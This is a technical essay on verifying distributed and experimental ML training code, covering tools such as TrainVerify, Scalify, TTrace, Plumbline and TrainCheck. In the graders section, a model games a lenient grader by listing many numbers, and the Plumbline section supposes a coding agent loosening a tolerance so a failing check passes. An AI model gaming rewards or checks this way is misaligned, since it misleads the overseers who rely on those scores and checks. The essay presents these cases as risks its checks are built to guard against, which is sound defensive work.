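Configuration is also unusually easy to check, because it is a finite list of rules. Suppose sandboxes may connect to a package server, the package server may connect to a build machine, and the build machine may read the model weights. Each rule looks reasonable to the person who approves it, but together they give an attacker a route from a sandbox to the weights. The one-sentence specification is that no chain of permitted connections leads from a sandbox to the weights. A program can check every chain in seconds and run again whenever someone edits a rule. DSec's design would make this check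 simpler, because sandboxes and the trusted training servers can communicate only through one gateway.

Such rules may change daily while the requirement stays the same for years. An incident like OpenAI's may lead a lab to add requirements, but the old ones will usually still apply. Anthropic lists automated policy enforcement as desirable experience for a security role, so whoever holds that role would be a natural owner for the work.

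The program reads the configuration files, but the live network may differ from them, for example after an engineer opens a connection by hand during an emergency. The team should therefore also start an ordinary sandbox every few hours and have it try to reach the weights.

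## Checking training computation against a reference

The correct result of a training step changes with every new architecture, and nobody can write it down in advance. A team can still check its fast training code against a reference, which is a slower, simpler program for the same model. The specification is that the fast code must give the same result as the reference, apart from rounding. Engineers can rewrite the fast code as often as they like without changing this specification. When researchers change the architecture, they have to update the reference but not the specification.

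Most teams already have something close to a reference, because researchers usually define a model as if it ran on one very large GPU. Engineers write much of the error-prone code later, when they split that computation across thousands of GPUs.

### A missing all-reduce

Tensor parallelism divides a single layer's weight matrix among several GPUs. Suppose a layer multiplies an input x, which has two numbers, by a 2 × 2 matrix W, and each of two GPUs holds one column of W:

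```
x = [1  2]     W = [1   3]     target = [3  0]
                   [2  -1]

GPU 0 holds the column (1, 2):     1×1 + 2×2    = 5
GPU 1 holds the column (3, -1):    1×3 + 2×(-1) = 1
```

The outputs are too high by 2 and 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so it starts at 2.5. To keep the example small, W stays fixed and training adjusts only x, of which each GPU has its own copy. The gradient of x is the sum of the two columns, each multiplied by the error in its output:

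```
2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, -1) = (2, 4) + (3, -1) = (5, 3)
```

GPU 0 can calculate only (2, 4), and GPU 1 only (3, −1). An all-reduce should add the two and give both GPUs (5, 3). If a programmer leaves it out, nothing crashes, and each GPU updates its copy of x with its own part of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, this happens:

| Updates | Loss in a correct run | Loss reported without the all-reduce | True loss of GPU 0's copy |
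|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.243 |

The reported loss is misleading because the first output comes from GPU 0's copy of x and the second from GPU 1's. Each GPU adjusts its copy until its own output is right, so the reported loss goes to zero. But the finished model has only one x. If the team saves GPU 0's copy, the model's loss never gets below 0.18, whereas the loss in the correct run goes to zero.

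Megatron-LM's developers once fixed a missing all-reduce in a layer with fixed weights. Lu and colleagues use such a layer as their main example. They also searched the histories of three frameworks for faults in how the code divides work among devices, and found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler.

### Proving that an execution plan matches the model

TrainVerify, the system that Lu and colleagues built, tries to prove that an execution plan calculates the same thing as the single-device model. It works in six steps:

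1. It traces the single-device code into a graph of operations, then adds the backward pass, the optimizer step and measurements such as the size of the gradient. This logical graph is the specification.
2. It gets a second graph, the execution plan, from nnScaler, a framework that divides models among GPUs automatically.
3. It records the lineage of each tensor, meaning how the pieces on the GPUs make up the whole. In the example, the two columns sit side by side to form W, the two partial gradients add up to the full gradient, and after the all-reduce each GPU should have a copy of the full gradient.
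4. It replaces the numbers with symbols. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two outputs, the first entry of the full gradient is e₁w₁₁ + e₂w₁₂, and GPU 0's part is only e₁w₁₁.
5. It cuts both graphs into short stages at tensors whose lineage it knows. It checks each stage on the assumption that the stage's inputs match, and then links the results into one proof. Many stages can run at once.
6. Within each stage, it shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a tiny matrix can stand in for a huge one. A dimension that the operation sums over must keep at least two entries, or the addition would disappear.

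The solver Z3 then checks whether the equations the lineage requires hold for all values of the symbols. Without the all-reduce, GPU 0's gradient would have to equal the full gradient, which fails whenever e₂w₁₂ isn't zero. TrainVerify reports specific numbers for which the equation fails. The symbols represent exact real numbers, so rounding can't cause a false alarm. Lu and colleagues also prove that agreement on the small tensors implies agreement at full size, provided the operations follow a regular pattern. Operations that don't, such as choosing the largest few entries of a list, need separate treatment.

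The largest plans Lu and colleagues verified were for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048. According to the published paper, verification took 8 and 9 hours respectively on one server with 32 processor cores, down from 47 and 31 hours in the preprint. For the published tests, they used a different server, ran more solvers at once, and shrank the tensors stage by stage instead of shrinking the whole model first. Neither paper shows how much each change contributed to the speedup.

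Nine hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks. A lab that updated its code daily, as ByteDance did during one run, could check each new plan overnight. Smaller plans take much less time to check, and one for Llama 3 8B took about 12 minutes.

To test TrainVerify on real bugs, Lu and colleagues recreated 14 from the three frameworks in nnScaler's plans for a model on eight GPUs. TrainVerify caught all 14, each in under a minute, which is good evidence that it can recognise such bugs in a plan. However, TrainVerify needs a graph and a lineage, and Megatron-LM provides neither, so the result doesn't show that Megatron-LM's developers could have run it on their own code.

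When a new architecture introduces new operations, someone has to write a symbolic version of each one, but a model that only rearranges existing operations needs no new versions. Lu and colleagues wrote symbolic versions of 40 operations in 32 hours, or about 0.2 person-months. That is very little upkeep by the standards of the break-even calculation, although it excludes the work of building TrainVerify and connecting it to another framework.

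TrainVerify leaves out several parts of the calculation:

- It assumes that kernels and communication libraries work correctly, and doesn't check how they manage memory.
- It can't detect rounding problems.
- It treats the optimizer as a simple local update, and supports only one way of dividing the optimizer's data among GPUs.
- It assumes that the logical model is what the researchers intended. If they wrote the wrong formula, TrainVerify will prove that the execution plan faithfully calculates the wrong formula.

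Deliberate approximations also complicate the check. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token only to experts on a limited group of machines to reduce communication. That changes the result, so the plan no longer matches the exact model. TrainVerify lets the user replace the approximate step with an exact one in the proof. The proof then covers the rest of the plan, but somebody has to test the approximation separately.

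### Layout contracts and graph rewriting

The lineage in TrainVerify is a layout contract, a statement of how the pieces of a tensor on different devices make up the whole. Systems that divide tensors among devices need some such record, and PyTorch's version is DTensor. These contracts suit code that changes often because they are only a few words long, and a contract such as "split by columns" stays true when someone rewrites the kernel that multiplies the columns.

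Mistakes in layout are easy to make and often silent. Suppose a program stores two tokens from each of three texts, a, b and c, with one row for each position:

```
stored:             a1 b1 c1
                    a2 b2 c2

transposed:         a1 a2        reshaped:    a1 b1
                    b1 b2                     c1 a2
                    c1 c2                     b2 c2
```

The next layer expects one text per row. Transposing the table produces that layout, but reshaping it mixes up the texts, because reshaping reads the entries in order and starts a new row after every two. Both results have three rows and two columns, so a test of the shape passes either way.

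*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a real bug of this kind in an Amazon library. The paper's tool, Scalify, also compares a single-device graph with a distributed one, but mostly avoids solving equations. It goes through the two graphs together, applying rules about how their tensors are related. Under one rule, if two devices each hold half of the entries that a matrix product sums over, each device's result is a partial sum. Under another, an all-reduce turns partial sums into complete copies.

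In the example with the missing all-reduce, Scalify's rules would label the gradient on each GPU as a partial sum. The next operation requires a complete gradient, so no rule applies, and the tool reports the line of code where this happens. That line is usually close to the mistake. But a missing all-reduce has no faulty line, so Scalify can point only to the function that uses the partial sum.

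Scalify checked Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer, partly because it reuses its results for layers with the same structure. Zulkifli and colleagues contrast this with the days TrainVerify needed, but that figure comes from the preprint. The comparison is also uneven because they tested Scalify on graphs for running a finished model on 32 processor cores. Those graphs have no backward pass, so the tests didn't cover gradients, where the all-reduce was missing in the example. Zulkifli and colleagues say the method would work for training too.

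Scalify found 17 of the 19 known bugs recreated to test it. The other two arose outside the stage of the software that produces the graph. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's libraries. A pass is reliable if the rules are right, but a failure may only mean that the rule for a correct piece of code is missing. The rules and the code for individual operations take up about 6,500 lines. Adding support for one more kind of parallelism took two rules and 30 lines, but Scalify doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs.

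A layout contract can be wrong too. TrainVerify found an error in nnScaler's own example code, where an annotation allowed the framework to divide a long text between GPUs without dividing the table of word positions in the same way, so each GPU numbered its part of the text from the beginning. The contract was short enough that someone could have found the mistake by reading it, but apparently nobody had.

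### Comparing the numbers from one training step

A team can run both programs and compare the numbers instead of reasoning about graphs. Teams usually train for a while and look at the loss, which can take hours. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Megatron-LM looked up the wrong entries in its embedding table. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3%. The paper's tool found the fault in 54 seconds from a single step.

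TTrace gives both programs the same weights and data, runs one step, and compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the model. A short annotation specifies how the distributed program splits each tensor, so that TTrace can reassemble the pieces. TTrace also checks that the pieces have no gaps or overlaps and that copies which should be identical match. The check on copies would catch the missing all-reduce by itself, since one GPU would have (2, 4) and the other (3, −1).

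The hard part is deciding how much difference from the reference to allow. Training often uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and a distributed program adds numbers in a different order than the reference does, so the results almost never match exactly. A fixed tolerance doesn't work well because rounding errors build up as the data passes through more layers.

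TTrace therefore measures the tolerance. It runs the reference twice, the second time changing the input by a tiny random amount, about as much as rounding would. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors at each layer. If the distributed program differs from the reference by far more than this, it probably has a bug. Jiang and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and their test results on models of up to 128 layers were consistent with this. The two bugs they examined in detail caused errors roughly 100 times the precision of BF16, while rounding errors were about equal to that precision.

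A large error in an early layer affects everything after it. TTrace can therefore also give each part the same fresh inputs in both programs, so that only the faulty part produces a different result.

TTrace detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, plus three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. Using it takes fewer than ten lines of code, plus the annotations. Unlike TrainVerify, it tests the actual kernels, but only on the data in that one step. The reference also has to fit on one device, so engineers need to test a smaller version of the model, which can miss faults that appear only at full size.

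| | TrainVerify | Scalify | TTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Formulas from two graphs | Relations between tensors in two graphs | Numbers from one training step |
| What a pass covers | Every input, for one execution plan | Every input, for one compiled graph | One batch of data, usually on a small model |
| Does it test the real kernels? | No | No | Yes |
| Speed in one test | 8 hours for a plan with 8,192 GPUs | Under 3 minutes for an inference graph with 32 cores | 54 seconds for one bug |
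| Extra work after a change | A symbolic version of each new operation | Rules for new operations and kinds of parallelism | New annotations where the layout changes |

A lab could reasonably use TTrace during development and, if its framework can supply the graphs, TrainVerify before a very large run. TTrace would be easier to start with, particularly for a lab that uses Megatron-LM.

### References from outside the code

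TrainVerify, Scalify and TTrace all compare a distributed program with a single-device version of the same model. If both versions share code, they may share its mistakes. Wen and colleagues therefore took every reference for Amazon's Plumbline from outside the code under test.

Amazon's teams use Plumbline when they take a model that another company has released and train it further. The release provides most of the references:

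| Part of the run | Reference | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Versions that the framework declares | Exact match |
| Collective operations | Result worked out from the definition | Exact on every GPU |
| Training text | The release's own conversation format and tokenizer | The same tokens, with training on the right ones |
| Loading the model | Official settings and original checkpoint | Exact match |
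| Resuming a run | State at the moment of saving | Identical bits on every GPU |
| Exporting the model | Original checkpoint | Identical bits after a step with a learning rate of zero |
| Optimizer step | Recalculation at higher precision | Equal, or within the limits of rounding |
| Gradients in one step | The release's own model code, run on a CPU | Error no more than four times the measured noise |
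| Whole run | Published recipe | The run follows the recipe and stays stable |

Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills the model's weights with NaN, so any weight that the loader skips is easy to see. It also runs a training step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the model unchanged, so any difference after the export must come from the conversion. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also puts a deliberate fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects that fault.

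The gradient check uses the first few layers of the released model, enough to include every type of layer. It trains them for one step under each setting the framework supports and compares the gradients with the reference gradients. The error for a group of weights is the size of the difference divided by the size of the reference gradient.

Plumbline measures noise by running the same training step twice and by running the reference at both low and high precision. The limit is four times the larger of the two differences. For example, if repeated runs differ by 0.2% and low precision changes the reference by 0.5%, the limit is 2%.

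In one case the error was much larger than any such limit. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash's layers ran on eight GPUs, one set of weights received eight times the correct gradient, a relative error of 700% for those weights alone. The code had summed the gradient across the GPUs, and then a second all-reduce added the eight identical totals.

The choice of four times the noise as the limit is less certain. Wen and colleagues tested the check on three models and three frameworks. When a step had no known defect, the error under the standard recipe was at most 3.44 times the noise, and when the check caught a defect, the error was at least 4.35 times the noise. That leaves a fairly narrow gap around the limit. The second figure covers only defects that the check caught, so it couldn't have been below four, and a defect that caused a smaller error could have passed unnoticed.

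### What Plumbline found

Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks on individual parts of a run were the first to reveal 29 of the silent problems, while reading the code revealed two and training runs revealed one. Training runs were the first to reveal 20 of the other 29 problems. A team that already does short test runs would therefore get most of Plumbline's benefit from finding silent problems.

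Many of those were unrelated to dividing work among GPUs. In 11 cases the framework prepared the training text differently from the official release. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it left out the token that ends a reply, so the model received no training on when to stop. The loss looked normal because the model was still learning everything else. TrainVerify couldn't have found this, because the execution plan was correct and the error was in the data.

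In another case, the loader for a checkpoint of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b transposed a matrix in each of 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still right. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the test for stable training. An engineer who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the error at once.

Low precision caused a less obvious problem, and the loss again looked normal. When the optimizer updated weights stored in BF16 directly, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and an update of about that size is far too small to bridge the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value.

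All five problems with resuming a run were silent. In one, the optimizer's step count was lost, and the loss afterwards differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. An NVIDIA test for resumed runs allows a 1% difference in the loss, so it would have caught this fault at its worst but could miss a smaller one. Comparing the saved and restored states bit by bit avoids the need to choose a tolerance.

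Of the 61 problems, 27 came from software that the framework depends on, most often Megatron-LM or the code that connects new models to it. Developers release these components separately, so a framework may still use an old version after someone has fixed the fault. By the time of the paper, developers or users had fixed or reported 42 of the problems, and Amazon's team had been the first to raise only eight. Most of these were already known, but Plumbline showed which problems affected a particular combination of model and framework.

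### What has to change for a new model

Wen and colleagues designed Plumbline so that a new model or framework changes how a check connects to the code, but not what the check tests or what counts as a pass. For example, the rule that a resumed run must have the same state as the saved one applies to any model. To apply it in a new framework, someone only has to specify where that framework keeps the state.

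If this works, it is close to an ideal specification for research code. In the break-even calculation, a new architecture would add to upkeep but would not make the specification obsolete. The best evidence is that the same checks and rules ran on all 13 combinations of model and framework, including models with several unusual kinds of attention.

However, the evidence is limited to two months of tests, and all five models were mixture-of-experts models. Wen and colleagues don't report how much work each connection took, which a team would need to know to estimate upkeep. Someone also has to maintain a list of checks that grows by design, because each diagnosis ends with a proposed check that would catch the same problem next time.

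A coding agent does much of the connecting work. It reads the documentation, chooses settings to test and runs the checks. A person approves the plan and confirms each problem. The agent can't change the pass rules within a version of Plumbline. Otherwise, it might make a failing check pass by adjusting a tolerance without fixing anything.

The same checks help with diagnosis. One training run on eight machines ran out of memory and stopped, and the log didn't show which operation was responsible. The gradient check reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes. The agent then found an operation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text, and the formula for that operation's memory use exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the log. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 traced the problem to the code responsible.

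### Compilers and kernels

The proofs in TrainVerify go no lower than operations such as matrix multiplication, so the kernels and the compiler need separate checks. The reference for a kernel can be a simple implementation of the same formula, with a tolerance for rounding error.

Comparing an operation's results on a CPU and a GPU is an easy check, but it can miss many bugs. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a testing tool called TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs, 30 of which a CPU and GPU comparison would have missed. If the fault is in code that both versions use, they will agree on the wrong answer. Compilers are a likely source of such faults because they can transform a program before producing instructions for any particular chip.

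Compiler faults are also confusing to diagnose. One of the new bugs Scalify found was in the calculation of word positions, where the two graphs used different precision. The PyTorch function was correct and the compiler had introduced the difference, so an engineer who looked only at the Python code would not have found the bug.

Some coding agents already check their code against references like these. Wen and colleagues describe TritorX, an agent that writes kernels for Meta's own chips. A kernel counts as finished when it passes PyTorch's existing tests for the operation it implements. Another agent, ForgeTrain, builds an entire training engine. The engine's output has to match a trusted framework's bit for bit at chosen points before the agent starts making the engine faster.

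### Where references run out

A lab that invents an architecture has no official release to compare with. Even Amazon's team had this problem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the versions of the Hugging Face library they tested didn't include it. Plumbline therefore didn't determine whether that model's layers were correct. DeepSeek's code for running the finished model could serve as a partial reference, but it has no backward pass, so it couldn't be used to check the gradients. The team could also compare unusual settings with the framework's standard ones, but both use the same code for the new layers.

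Some frameworks run the reference code themselves, so a bug in the reference appears on both sides of the gradient check and the check passes. TrainVerify currently has a similar weakness because nnScaler produces both the logical graph and the execution plan. A mistake in how nnScaler reads the model's code could affect both in the same way.

Many of Plumbline's checks would still work on a brand new model. An all-reduce has the same definition in any model, a resumed run should start from its saved state, and the optimizer's formula is usually standard. The lab can also compare how it prepares text for training with how its own product prepares text for the finished model. The researchers' single-device version is a good reference for checking how work is divided among GPUs, even if its formula is wrong, because the multi-GPU version should still match it.

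To catch a wrong formula, the lab needs a second implementation that shares as little as possible with the first. For one new layer, that might be a few dozen lines of slow code, written by a colleague from the mathematical description and run at high precision on small inputs. A misreading of the description would go unnoticed only if both people made the same one. This is a modest amount of work for a layer in a flagship run. It is harder to justify for one of a hundred ideas that a researcher will try this month, and some of those ideas have no description except the researcher's code.

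## Finding checkable properties in experimental research code

A researcher knows a lot about what experimental code should do, even when the code is the only description of the idea and there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose someone adds a penalty for long replies to a training objective. The penalty should grow with length, it should count only tokens that the model wrote, and setting it to zero should restore the old objective exactly. A program can check each of these properties. Nobody can specify in advance whether the penalty will make the model more useful, since the experiment is meant to find that out.

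A specification can cover whether the code does what the researcher meant, but not whether the idea works. The two are easy to confuse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement-learning experiments on a few GPUs, describes failures with mixture-of-experts models in FP8, an 8-bit number format. A limit on block size and memory in the implementation caused the failures, though they looked like evidence against the format. In another case, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. If the code calculated that reward as written, no check of the code would have helped, because the reward itself was wrong.

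Mistakes in research code are common enough to matter. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), most research code comes from scientists who rarely have access to expert review, and the most dangerous bugs in it are silent. The paper cites a 1997 study in which agreement between independent implementations of the same algorithms fell from six significant figures to one.

### Properties that survive a change of idea

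Some requirements apply to almost any experiment, whatever the researcher is trying out:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Shapes and types | `assert logits.shape == (batch, length, vocab)` |
| No leakage between packed documents | Rewriting one document doesn't change the predictions for the next |
| Masks cover the intended tokens | The tokens that count towards the loss spell out the model's reply and nothing else |
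| Determinism under a fixed seed | Two ten-step runs with the same seed report identical losses |
| The data mixture matches its settings | The same seed, files and weights always produce the same batch |
| Parameters that should update do | One step changes every trainable weight and no frozen one |
| The sampler and trainer agree | Both give a reply nearly the same probability |
| A grader ignores irrelevant formatting | `grade("42") == grade(" **42** ")` |

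Few of these checks need the correct output of the model. Many compare two outputs instead. For example, training code often packs several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. The model should normally predict each document from its own text, so this test replaces the first document and looks at the second:

```python
n = len(doc_a)
before = model(pack([doc_a, doc_b]))[n:]
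after = model(pack([other, doc_b]))[n:]     # other also has n tokens
assert torch.equal(before, after)
```

The test would still work if the architecture or loss changed. A researcher who wants attention to cross document boundaries can delete it, but should do so deliberately because, according to training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), packing changes the loss.

*torchtest2* uses the same method on batches of images, and it found a bug in GCViT, an image model in a widely used library. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives all of an image's windows the same summary of the whole image. For images A and B with two windows each, the summaries should be in the order A, A, B, B, but the code ordered them A, B, A, B. Some windows therefore got the summary of a different image, and the model's prediction for one image depended on which others were in the batch. The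 outputs changed by up to 0.01, compared with an average size of 0.21, and nobody could have seen the bug from the loss.

The comparison has to be strict because a real error can change the outputs very little. When torchtest2's developer deliberately mixed up examples in an untrained language model, the outputs changed by only about 0.0000025.

Masking errors are common in reinforcement learning, where a sequence can contain a prompt, text the model generated and the output of tools. Verma lists training on tool output and counting padding in the loss among the field's mistakes that raise no error. Zhou and colleagues found that two of the frameworks in use at ByteDance masked different tokens.

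Determinism is useful because it exposes other faults. Zhou and colleagues could match runs bit for bit even when the code was several commits apart, so a researcher who tidies up a prototype can require exactly the same numbers as before. Making a whole production system deterministic would slow it down too much, but a ten-step test can use slower, deterministic settings.

Agreement between sampler and trainer is a property specific to reinforcement learning, where one program generates replies and another updates the weights. The update formula relies on both programs assigning about the same probability to the same reply. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes large differences that appeared when developers split a Qwen3 model across GPUs. Verma limits the average divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to 0.05 nats per token.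 When Verma stored the sampler's cache in FP8, the divergence was 7.61, and the two versions disagreed about the most likely next token roughly 40% of the time. The same limit applies whatever loss the researcher is testing.

### Graders

A grader is harder to check because the model learns from the grader's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that whether a model can exploit a grader's error matters more than how often the error occurs.

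Suppose one maths grader rejects 5% of correct answers because they are written as fractions. Another accepts any reply that contains the right number, and misgrades only 0.5% of ordinary replies. The second grader looks ten times better by error rate, but a model can learn to list every whole number from 0 to 100 and get full marks whenever the answer is one of them.

Requiring that adding a wrong answer to a reply never raises its score can rule out this kind of cheating without anyone collecting examples of it. A grader that fails to run must also stop with an error. Verma describes code that turned a missing score into zero, which would teach the model that its reply was wrong when the reply had not been graded.

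Someone still has to decide which formatting is irrelevant. If the task requires a boxed answer, a grader may be right to reject a correct answer that isn't boxed.

### Learning invariants from example runs

Researchers may not have time to write these checks or may not think of the right ones. TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built, infers invariants from runs that people trust, such as a library's official examples, and then checks them in other runs:

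1. It wraps the library's functions so that every call leaves a record, and it also records changes to the model and optimizer. To save space, it stores a hash of each tensor instead of the numbers.
2. It fills in templates with what it finds in the records. There are five main templates: two values stay equal, one event happens during another, calls happen in a certain order, a call's arguments are always the same or always different, and a call's output has a certain attribute.
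3. It tests each candidate rule on all the records and separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed.
4. It looks for a precondition that is true in every case where the rule held and in none where it failed. If it can't find one, it discards the rule.
5. In a new run, it records only what the chosen rules need and checks them as training proceeds.

Step 4 lets TrainCheck catch the BLOOM bug, in which copies of some layers on different GPUs stopped matching. The rule that weights are equal across GPUs failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split between GPUs. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have dropped it. But the weights that matched were all labeled as not split, and TrainCheck made that label the rule's precondition. It learned this from a two-GPU run with a different optimizer. When the researchers reproduced the bug,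 TrainCheck reported it in the third training step, one step after the bug first had an effect.

TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 real silent errors that the researchers reproduced, all within one step of the fault taking effect. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught two. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs, three of which developers have fixed. It missed a wrong calculation of the number of training steps because it doesn't track ordinary Python numbers. It could miss a mistyped coefficient in a new loss for the same reason.

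On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six programs that did a similar task, and below 5% when it had learned from two or three. But it can produce many more irrelevant reports when the new program differs from the examples. In one case, the user's optimizer held an old set of parameters, so the model never learned. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine. Another 26 were reported because the program never called ReLU, a function that the example used but this model didn't need. The researchers found these easy to dismiss, but an experimental architecture is meant to differ from the examples, so its author should expect some irrelevant reports.

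TrainCheck also has few examples to learn from when a feature is new. One of the 20 errors was in mixture-of-experts code, and only one of the 15 tutorials available for the code's framework trained such a model. TrainCheck is therefore better at checking how an experiment uses its framework than at checking what is new in the experiment.

Checking 100 rules with TrainCheck typically added less than 2% overhead, though tiny models ran up to 1.6 times slower. On a two-week experiment with 64 GPUs, 2% is about 430 GPU-hours. On a three-month run with 9,600 GPUs, it is equivalent to about 21 person-months at the rate assumed earlier, as much as all the expert work on ShardStore's checks. A lab could avoid most of this overhead by checking only the first few hundred steps and the steps after each code change. TrainCheck also interferes with PyTorch's compiler, so the lab would have to run those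 steps uncompiled.

### What general checks can't reach

Unlike TrainCheck, torchtest2 needs no example runs. It applies 18 handwritten checks to a model and one batch of data, usually in about a second, and then restores the model. On 191 models not used in its development, it caught 78% of deliberately inserted bugs. A popular test, which trains on one batch to see whether the loss falls, caught 22%. That test misses bugs that make a model mix up its examples or ignore its attention mask, because the loss falls anyway.

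The results on real bugs are much weaker. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems in a dataset from Stack Overflow, 13 caused an error message, six were questions instead of bugs, and nine were silent bugs. A tool that tests a model before training could catch only three of the nine, and torchtest2 flagged all three. This fits the earlier result for TrainCheck's public collection, where such a tool could catch three of 18. The 78% is therefore good evidence about bugs inside a model but weak evidence about research code as a whole, where most silent bugs are in the code around the model.

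Some of those bugs would still be easy to specify. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and labels separately. A test could require that every input keeps its label after shuffling.

A more basic objection is that silent bugs have no universal oracle, because the correct result depends on what a function means and how a program uses it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, which introduced TransFuzz. They divide silent bugs into nine types and find that eight have no fully general oracle. They studied established libraries with documentation, so the problem should be worse for a newly invented function.

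The exception is a wrong gradient, which can be checked numerically even for a loss that nobody has used before. The slope of any smooth function is roughly the change in its output divided by a small change in its input. For x² at x = 3, moving 0.01 either way gives 9.0601 and 8.9401, and their difference divided by 0.02 is 6, the correct gradient. The same calculation can check handwritten gradient code. One of torchtest2's 20 invented but realistic bugs was gradient code with a missing factor, and none of the other methods in the comparison caught it.

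But the new loss can still be wrong. If the researcher types a plus sign where the length penalty needs a minus, the shapes are right, the run is deterministic, every parameter updates and the gradient is correct for the formula in the code. The researcher can catch this by working out a small case by hand. For example, if two replies differ only in length, the 100-token reply should score lower than the 50-token one. This check takes a few minutes and records what the researcher meant, which no general tool can infer.

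### Throwaway experiments

Most experimental ideas fail, and their code then has no further use. Writing specifications for it delays work on the next idea. Hugging Face says iteration speed is what consistently sets successful training teams apart, and recommends running small tests as fast as possible. Verma advises expecting the first one to three runs to fail and reserving an extra 20–30% of the computing budget for them. The break-even calculation also weighs against writing specifications for small experiments.

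However, nobody knows in advance which code is throwaway. Hugging Face also recommends adding each change that works to the baseline and testing the next change against that, so the code for a successful two-week experiment may stay in use for years. SmolLM3's seed bug passed from small tests into the main run, although a check that the two halves of a layer start with different weights would have taken seconds. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025) records that the fix was to add each GPU's number to the seed.

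Bugs that inflate scores are more common among successful experiments than among the rest. Suppose that two out of 100 experiments have such a bug, for instance because test questions leaked into the training data, and that five of the other 98 succeed because their ideas work. The team sees seven successes, two of them false, so a bug in 2% of all the experiments affects 29% of those the team wants to build on.

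The opposite error is harder to correct. If a bug makes a good idea look bad, the team drops the idea and never looks at the code again. Checks at promotion can't catch this bug, so it makes sense to run the general checks on every experiment, as long as the researcher doesn't have to write anything. A lab could build these checks into its shared training script.

### When to require checks

Checks written for a particular experiment can wait until other work is about to depend on it. A lab could require them at whichever of these comes first:

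- The code or its result becomes part of the baseline for other experiments.
- Someone outside the project starts to use the code.
- A single run will use more than 20,000 GPU-hours.

The 20,000 GPU-hour threshold comes from the earlier prices. A day spent writing checks costs about as much as 1,000 GPU-hours. If the checks have a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise ruin the run, they pay for themselves when the run uses more than 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 13 days on 64 GPUs. A lab can substitute its own figures. If a coding agent cut the work to an hour, the threshold would fall to 2,500 GPU-hours, about the size of one of SmolLM3's small tests. SmolLM3's main run used roughly 276,000 GPU-hours, so a day of work on checks would have been worthwhile even with a 0.4% chance of catching such a fault.

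When promoting a prototype, the team should rerun the general checks with the number format, kernels and division among GPUs that the large run will use, since the prototype may never have run that way. The author should add a few hand-worked cases and, for a new layer, a slow reference implementation. Then the team should repeat the experiment that justified the promotion, with the checks on, to see whether its result was a false success. This requires a record of the original command and software versions. Verma once found that a method for speeding up text generation barely worked under a later version of the software, and couldn't isolate the cause because the original settings were lost.

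Some changes need fewer checks than others. Verma sorts methods for faster sampling by how they could go wrong. A method that does the same calculation in a different way needs only evidence that it is faster. One that should give identical outputs also needs evidence that it does. An approximate method has to stay within the divergence limit and then pass a test on 500 held-out examples after a short training run. A lab could sort promoted code in the same way, so that a renamed setting needs less evidence than a new loss.

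Researchers in a hurry may copy a script instead of moving it into the shared code, which would bypass any checks there. The limit on GPU-hours is harder to avoid because the job scheduler can require a record that the checks passed on that exact version of the code before it starts a run above the limit. The scheduler should add up the hours of restarted jobs. Otherwise, a long run could stay under the limit by stopping and restarting every few days.

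## Having language models write the specifications

Until recently, nearly all the cost of a specification was people's time. ShardStore's checks took 21 person-months, and a TLA+ model of an existing system could take an expert months. Coding agents can now draft either kind for less than an hour of an engineer's time costs. A team still has to decide how far to trust the draft and how much time people should spend checking it.

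### From a repository to a reproduced bug

Cheng and colleagues built Specula to turn a system's repository into a list of reproduced bugs without human help. It directs a coding agent through six steps:

1. The agent reads the code, comments, tests, issue reports and revision history, and lists invariants. It has to give evidence for each one and state which failures, such as crashes, the invariant should survive.
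2. It writes a TLA+ model of the code. The invariants determine how much detail to include. For a concurrent hash map called Papaya, the model includes the marker and pointer in each slot, because one invariant says that no entry is lost. It leaves out the hash function.
3. It adds logging to the code, runs the system and replays the recorded traces against the TLA+ model. If the model can't follow a trace, the agent repairs the model or the logging.
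4. It derives smaller models for risky scenarios. A scenario about stale reads, for example, can rule out crashes and treat a whole leader election as one step, which leaves far fewer states to check.
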